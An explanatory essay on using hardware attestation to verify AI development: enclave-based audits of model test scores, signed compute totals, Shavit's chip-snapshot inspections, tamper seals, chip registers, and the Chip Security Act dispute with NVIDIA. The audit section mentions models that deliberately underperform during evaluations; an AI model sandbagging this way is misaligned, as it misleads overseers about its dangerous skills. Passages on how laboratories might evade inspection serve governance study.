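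Apple also requires at least two independent vendors' roots of trust for any component that could leak user data. An attacker who stole an Intel attestation key, as researchers did in 2025, should therefore also need to defeat another vendor's chip. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that Apple would phase in the full protections over the summer and publish all the software for inspection.

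Google offers a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a technical description, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Users' devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data, much as iPhones do. An audit helps people who trust the auditor, but for everyone else the record's value depends on whether researchers can get and examine the software behind each entry.

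The two services may also come to differ in what user data they retain. PCC deletes a user's data after each request, and Google's service has done the same until now. Google plans to add an encrypted memory that persists between sessions, with the keys held only on users' devices. A server running the same software could then respond differently to two people because their stored memories differ. Published measurements would not describe that memory, and they should not, because it is private.

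Apple and Google have a reason to publish, because they want customers to trust them with personal data. A laboratory under inspection may want to reveal as little as possible. It could put hashes in a public log without publishing the code, which would stop it from later changing its account of which code it used. But an outsider would learn only that the code had changed, and someone would still have to read the code to find out what it does.

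### A score instead of a hash

An inspector may not care which code a server runs if he can confirm that a model achieved a certain score on a safety test. Property-based attestation was hard to use for such checks because somebody had to certify in advance that the software had the property. But a server can measure a test score itself, just as Haldar and colleagues' virtual machine checked a file-sharing program's messages.

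Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for this. The model's developer doesn't want to give its weights to the auditor. The auditor doesn't want to give its test questions to the developer, who could train the model on them. An enclave lets them run the test without either seeing the other's secrets:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
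2. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates a key pair, and attests to both the image and its public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave hashes everything it has received and runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the test or the model can't alter the result.
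5. It signs a statement that joins the hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

In simplified form, the signed statement is

$$\text{Sign}\big(\text{PCRs},\; H(\text{model}),\; H(\text{test program}),\; H(\text{questions}),\; \text{score}\big)$$

The developer can't attach a good score to a different model, because that model would have a different hash. When someone later uses the model, another enclave loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log, and runs it only if the two match. The user receives each answer with an attestation that links it to the tested model.

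The prototype ran a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These had no GPU, so the team had to use a compressed version of the model. They sent it 500 prompts for each of three tests and compared the results with those from ordinary machines:

| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
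| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and would take about 15 hours for 100,000 tokens instead of eight minutes. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU. The enclave itself slowed the model by only 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Yin and Wang's later measurements suggest it could cost much less. They found a 27% loss of throughput, which raises the cost per token by about 37%, though they measured ordinary serving rather than an audit.

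The compressed model also shows how a correct attestation can mislead. The enclave can sign a statement that it made the compressed model from the full one, and a developer might use this to argue that a score for one applies to the other. The statement would show where the compressed model came from but not that it behaved like the full model, and in this test their accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points.

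### Who checks the test

In this design the regulator has to examine the test program and make sure that the score measures what the auditor claims, a role that nobody wanted in property-based attestation. A program that skipped difficult questions would still produce a validly signed score, but the score would be useless. Users can't easily check the program themselves because the questions are secret.

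This job is much smaller than certifying PCs, and a regulator has a reason to do it. There might be a few dozen important tests, the code for each could be short, and a regulator could use the same test for many models. Its staff could also reproducibly build the test program and confirm that the hash matches the one in the log.

A correctly run test can still mislead. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. If a model hid a dangerous skill this way, the enclave would correctly sign the low score. A developer could also run the tested model with different instructions, tools or filters, which can change its behavior without changing its weights. The inspector would want the attestation to cover those too, so some of the inventory would be needed again.

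The enclave's vendor also remains part of the TCB. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several vendors' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a score harder to fake. But each additional machine holds a copy of the weights and the questions, and an attacker needs to break into only one machine to steal both.

### A compute limit

Now suppose a laboratory has agreed not to use more than $10^{25}$ operations to train a model. A common estimate of the computation is

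$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so it stays under the limit. An approved training program could count the tokens and sign the total together with a hash of the finished weights.

The laboratory could then load those weights and train on another 10 trillion tokens. The second run would also use $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations and pass, but the final model would have taken $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. To catch this, the inspector needs each signed statement to also include a hash of the weights the run started from. He can then follow these hashes back to a run that began with random weights and add up the totals. If a statement is missing from the chain, he can't tell how much computation went into the model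 before that point.

Schnabl and colleagues' signed link between a full model and its compressed version already has this form. They suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), though their prototype didn't train anything. They also cite Proof-of-Training, a 2023 scheme by Sun and Zhang that traces which data and weights a model came from. A computation can also be proved mathematically without trusting any chip, but Schnabl and colleagues describe one such method as orders of magnitude slower.

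A large training run would be harder to attest than a test because it uses many servers at once. Each server would have to report its share of the run, and the inspector would need to know that no share was missing or counted twice. Yin and Wang studied the connections inside one server and left the networks between servers to future work.

The agreement would also have to define what counts toward the total, including whether to count the work of a model that writes training data for another model. The training program can count only what it is programmed to count, so the inspector has to approve both the definition and the code. Even then, the chain would include only the runs that the laboratory had chosen to attest. The inspector would need another way to find runs on servers that never reported to him.

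## Inspecting a data centre through its own chips

A laboratory's signed training totals cover only the runs it chose to attest. To find the others, an inspector can start from the chips, because a large training run occupies thousands of them for weeks.

Suppose two rival countries agree that no laboratory will train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations, the limit from the previous section. One country makes AI accelerators and the other imports them. A laboratory in the importing country has 100,000 accelerators in a data centre that it owns, guards and powers. An inspector from the chipmaking country wants to use the accelerators themselves to check that the laboratory has kept to the limit.

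The inspector has to assume that the laboratory will cheat if it can still look honest. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls such a party a covert adversary, and his paper is the starting point for much of the later work.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's scheme would work like this:

1. At random moments, firmware on each accelerator pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The laboratory stores the copy, and the firmware keeps a hash of it where no other software can write.
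2. The laboratory keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. It gives the inspector only hashes of these.
3. The inspector picks accelerators at random from a register of who owns which chip, and reads their stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the laboratory has to name a transcript that leads to those weights.
5. The two sides load the transcript into a small cluster that they both trust and that has no outside connection. They rerun a few short stretches of the training and compare the results.
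6. If the transcript is genuine, a program on the same cluster checks whether the run broke the rules.

The snapshots have to come at random moments, or the laboratory could load harmless weights just before each one. The inspector never sees the data or the weights, because they stay inside the shared cluster.

Step 5 is the least certain part. Small hardware errors mean that repeating a stretch of training never gives exactly the same weights, so the inspector has to accept anything close enough:

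$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here $W_{i+k}$ denotes the reported weights $k$ steps after checkpoint $i$, $W'_{i+k}$ the weights from the rerun, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. A forger can exploit the tolerance, and researchers have already defeated the original version of this test. Shavit's problem is harder, because the laboratory knows the true transcript and might use more computing power for a forgery than it used for the run. He leaves a secure method to future research. In the meantime, he suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it checks nuclear programmes.

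### Finding one run among 100,000 chips

The inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. In Shavit's calculations an NVIDIA H100 performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, so $10^{25}$ operations take about 116,000 chip-days. To finish in 30 days, a laboratory would need about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of a fleet of 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one by the end of the month, so about 3.7% of the fleet will carry evidence of the run.

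If a fraction $q$ of the chips carries evidence, the number the inspector has to examine to find at least one with probability $p$ is

$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For a 90% chance, this gives 62 chips a month. A run spread over a year would need only about 320 chips, but the laboratory would face twelve monthly inspections, so its chance of escaping detection would hardly change.

A snapshot from the first $10^{25}$ operations does not prove that a run exceeded that amount, because the laboratory could have stopped the run soon afterwards. The calculation therefore applies to a run that reaches twice that amount. To account for this, Shavit sets the formula's threshold at half the real limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

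He also estimated how many inspections would be needed worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about $10^{25}$ operations would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

These numbers depend on two assumptions, that the firmware on each chip is genuine and that the register lists every chip.

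### An owner with a workshop

Shavit would prefer chips to report their logs remotely, but he doesn't think attestation alone would restrain a well-funded cheat. Anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and its check on signed firmware. He therefore proposes that an inspector handle the sampled chips in person, match their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. A laboratory that doesn't want foreigners in its data centre could remove the storage from the servers and send them to a neutral site.

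This relies on tampering leaving marks. Shavit expected most hardware attacks to damage the chip in ways an owner could hardly hide, especially from an inspector who had put a seal on it. The memory attacks of 2025 weaken that expectation, because they relied on a small board that an owner could unplug before the inspector arrived. Such an attack would break a seal on the whole server but not one on the processor.

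*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing the accelerator, all its memory and a second chip, called a guarantee processor, in one tamper-proof case. If anyone tried to open the case, a detection system would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs reports. It could also blow tiny fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. The design keeps this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody, including the manufacturer, can trigger it remotely.

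The inspector in the example may not need the fuses. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verification requires only that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. A case that disables the chip is for agreements about future use, where learning of a violation a month later would be too late.

The condition about large numbers helps the inspector, because a hidden run needs thousands of altered chips. Suppose the laboratory alters the firmware on the 3,900 chips it needs, so that they record nothing, and the inspector has to rely on the seals. For a 90% chance of catching it each month, he has to examine:

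| Chance that examining an altered chip reveals the tampering | Chips to examine each month |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 5% | 1,193 |

Mediocre seals are therefore good enough unless the laboratory has learned to defeat them. A laboratory with a state's support could practise opening the case. Ruining 100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost it $3 million, and it could report them as ordinary failures. To catch this, the inspector would have to see the remains of every dead chip, whereas Shavit would investigate only owners that lost many.

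Cameras could watch the racks between visits, but the laboratory supplies their power, and a picture of a closed rack doesn't show what the chips are computing. Inspectors living on site could check a failed camera at once, but this would put foreigners permanently beside the laboratory's most valuable secrets. Avoiding that was one of the main attractions of attestation. Shavit also warns that the strictest arms control measures may have limited use, because they can make countries less willing to comply.

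*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers a wider set of tools, including location checks and licences that a chip needs to keep working. The first challenge it lists is physical tampering.

### Machines that never report

The inspector chooses his sample from the register. If the laboratory's 3,900 chips aren't on it, he will never examine any of them, however large the sample.

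Shavit would start the register at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips, so inspectors could watch the production lines, possibly by continuous video. They would then follow each wafer until the finished chip reached its owner. If a wafer or chip went missing, the last holder would be responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds random checks on where chips are and who owns them, from manufacture to destruction.

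The register would be incomplete from the start. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the security features his proposal needs, and governments may be unable to find them. Smuggled chips would also be missing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, an AI chip researcher, as saying that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 GPUs and go straight into a data centre. That many H100s could perform $10^{25}$ operations in 12 days.

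A factory's records can also list the buyer accurately but miss the real customer, if the buyer is a front company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. An importing country might instead build its own factories. Shavit expected other countries to notice this because they would see it buying lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but this would not work if the country learned to make the machines itself.

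*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an independent check based on electricity use. Inspectors count the chips in a data centre by their identifiers, calculate how much power those chips should draw and compare the result with the meter reading. If the laboratory hid its 3,900 extra chips in the same building, they would add about 4% to the accelerators' consumption, which a change in workload could easily explain. The method is better at exposing a large hidden cluster, and it works only if the building that houses the chips is metered.

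Some chips would also be exempt by agreement. The same accelerators run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish these from AI training. Until someone finds one, his guarantee covers only the chips that the laboratory allows the inspector to monitor.

### Whose key signs the report

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is a working example of how much depends on the manufacturer. According to NVIDIA, the owner installs a small program on each server, which collects signed measurements from the GPUs. NVIDIA supplies the root key, the reference values and the service that returns a pass or fail once a day or on demand.

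This might satisfy an inspector from the chipmaking country, but the laboratory's government can't be sure that the next firmware update won't make the chips report more than the agreement allows or shut them down.

The agreement works in both directions, so the importing country also sends inspectors to laboratories in the chipmaking country. The chipmaking country's government could order the manufacturer to certify chips that don't exist, or to sign firmware that ignores certain runs, and every signature would still be valid. Shavit mentions the danger of collusion between a chipmaker and the inspected party, and considers it most important when that party is a powerful state.

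He suggests building the root of trust from an open-source design such as Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to use by 2023. Experts in both countries could search the design for backdoors, but they would still need to establish that the factory had built the chip to that design. For software, they could check this with a reproducible build by comparing two hashes, but a finished chip has no hash to compare.

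The two governments could also share control of the keys. Each accelerator might need a certificate from each country, so that neither could pass off a nonexistent chip as real on its own. The importing country's officials would have to be at the factory when the chip received its key. Otherwise they might certify a key that the manufacturer had copied, as Intel kept copies of the root keys for SGX. Firmware could also need a signature from each government. But each government could then block an urgent security fix, and each would learn of the flaw while the other's chips still had it.

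*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way to depend less on the accelerators' keys. Devices that both sides have vetted would record a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips, while separate sensors would measure the power the chips draw. To cheat, a laboratory would have to fool both systems with consistent false data. The devices would still sit in the laboratory's building, so they would need seals too. But neither country would have to buy them from its rival, and they can be much simpler than an accelerator.

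### When a chip doesn't answer

Attestation also has to account for refusals to cooperate, which Shavit treats as a sign of guilt, as an auditor would. He cites the START treaties on nuclear missiles as a precedent. Under them, Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

A chip that doesn't respond is more ambiguous evidence of cheating than a missile base closed to inspectors, because the chip may just be broken. If 1% of the laboratory's 100,000 chips are broken or under repair at any time, 1,000 will not respond, and 1,000 working H100s could complete the forbidden run in 116 days. The agreement would need to limit how long a chip could go without responding before the laboratory had to produce it for inspection.

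It would also need a penalty, and the two countries have different ones available. The chipmaking country can stop selling accelerators. If the importing country stopped buying them, that would hurt the manufacturer but wouldn't reduce the supply of chips to the other country's laboratories.

### The alleged backdoor in NVIDIA's chips

Fear of a foreign manufacturer's key has already caused a public dispute. In May 2025, US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to stop AI chips from reaching China. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill would have required built-in location verification within 180 days.

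Transformer describes one popular way to verify a chip's location. Suppose an American exporter has sold a GPU to a company in Malaysia. A trusted server nearby sends the GPU a challenge, the GPU signs its answer, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the answer came from at most 1,000 km away. The owner can slow the answer down but can't speed it up. Measuring the delay also defeats the relay that works against ordinary attestation, because forwarding the challenge to a GPU in China takes extra time. But someone who had extracted the GPU's key could use it to answer challenges from Malaysia after sending the GPU to China.

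On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its H20, a chip sold in China, could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator demanded an explanation and documents. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it referred to the American lawmakers' proposals and said American experts had revealed that the tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

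NVIDIA denied it the same day and again in August, when its chief security officer published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged confidence in the systems that used it. The comparison suits a kill switch better than a location check, since a signed answer to a challenge doesn't let anyone read or control the chip. NVIDIA accepted software monitoring if it was optional and the user controlled it.

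The exchange resembles the one over Palladium, when critics said a security chip had powers that its makers denied. But in 2002 Safford could point to a published specification, whereas NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs attest. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a closed chip lacks a secret function, a worry that Schoen credited to Weis. Manufacturers do have power over their chips. Shavit notes that NVIDIA once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs, though it announced the limit.

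Microsoft wanted attestation on PCs, and many of its customers objected. In 2025, American lawmakers wanted location controls on chips, but both the manufacturer and the Chinese government opposed them. China was suspicious of the controls and had far more power to resist them than a PC user, because it can tell its companies not to buy the chips.

The concern didn't keep Chinese companies from buying chips for long. In January 2026 China let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, a more powerful chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. This suggests that Beijing was willing to accept the risk when it needed the chips, but it is weak evidence on whether the risk was real.

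### What the Chip Security Act would require

Cotton's bill met resistance in the United States too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that location verification would create new weaknesses in the systems that depend on the chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version didn't require companies to add tracking or remote shutdown.

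That June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor in the House, offered an amendment that gives companies several ways to comply. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a "chip security mechanism" can be a location check of the kind described above or a regular inventory at the customer's site. It can also be an "attestation" by a reliable American company that all the chips are accounted for, which is a promise by people and carries no signature from a chip.

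The Commerce Department could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, much like Shavit's register, except that one government would hold it. It could also require companies to report chips they can't account for and any evidence of tampering. Within two years, the department would have to study how easily owners could defeat the checks and what that would cost them.

Both sides have exaggerated how the bill treats kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support, claims that the bill explicitly forbids them. Huizenga's text says only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing or changes to hardware. A manufacturer could still add one, and the department would keep its powers under other laws. NVIDIA's warning about kill switches doesn't describe this version either, because a company could comply without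 giving anyone a new way to control a chip.

None of its requirements apply to chips inside the United States. This is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but it makes the law a poor model for mutual inspection.

### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

NVIDIA has changed its position the most. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). On 30 November 2026, under heavy scrutiny over smuggling, NVIDIA announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to run Fleet Intelligence. It said the tool would verify the chips' location for American export checks, and that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

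The software can't disable a GPU, according to TechSpot, and its code is open to inspection. The new rule is therefore consistent with NVIDIA's denial of kill switches. But in 2025 NVIDIA defended monitoring by saying it was optional, and it is now mandatory for these customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA hasn't said what will happen to a customer who refuses.

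Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs by then, but it can attest only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can't attest the H20 or H200, the chips at the centre of the argument with China, because they belong to the older Hopper generation. NVIDIA has also stopped selling the H200 in China.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, and that the Trump administration had commented on that package of chip bills without endorsing it. On 3 December the last committee chairman who had to approve the act agreed to include it in the final bill. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Even if the act became law, the department would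 have a year to write the rules.

The more ambitious schemes are much further from use. Sealed enclosures, vetted network taps and Shavit's snapshots all need new hardware or firmware and two governments willing to accept them.

### Does consent by treaty settle the matter?

Schoen objected to attestation that an owner can't falsify, because a bank could impose it on a customer who gained nothing from it. A treaty seems to remove this objection, because the importing country negotiates the terms, decides what the chips may report and receives the same rights to inspect its rival's laboratories.

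It also has a reason to want reports that it can't falsify. Shavit describes rivals who would all prefer to test their models more carefully but can't tell whether the others are doing so. An honest country with an owner override couldn't reassure anyone. It is like the gamers who let a publisher check their PCs because they want the other players checked too. It might also gain access to better chips, since Shavit suggests that the United States could relax its export controls if it could verify how China used the chips.

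One reply is that the wrong party has consented, because a government signs the treaty but the private laboratory that has to open its data centre may have opposed it. This objection applies to most treaties and regulation, so it is more about how a country makes its laws than about attestation.

Unequal power is a better objection. A country that depends on imported accelerators may sign because it has no other supplier. Chip buyers already face similar pressure. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells GPU servers in Southeast Asia, as saying the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for chips. He also complained that honest customers in Malaysia now face a new layer of checks. Those customers can decline in the same sense that the bank's customer can.

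Enforcement also conflicts with consent, because inspection works only if countries are penalised for refusing it, and consent given under threat of a penalty means little. A treaty can reconcile the two by leaving countries free to stay out but penalising those that join and then break its terms. It also needs to give members a way to leave. A government can withdraw with a few months' notice, but its laboratories would still have 100,000 accelerators controlled by firmware signed abroad. Unless the treaty let them replace that firmware on withdrawal, they would remain subject to controls they no longer consented to.

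Even genuine consent doesn't make the evidence true. A country that plans to cheat will sign a treaty as readily as an honest one, and its engineers will have the same access to the chips. A treaty can answer Schoen's objection about coercion if the states are of similar strength and have a real right to leave. Its value to the inspector is that it lets him demand other checks, such as sealing the hardware, metering its electricity and counting the machines on site. No bank could have asked a customer to accept such checks on her home PC.
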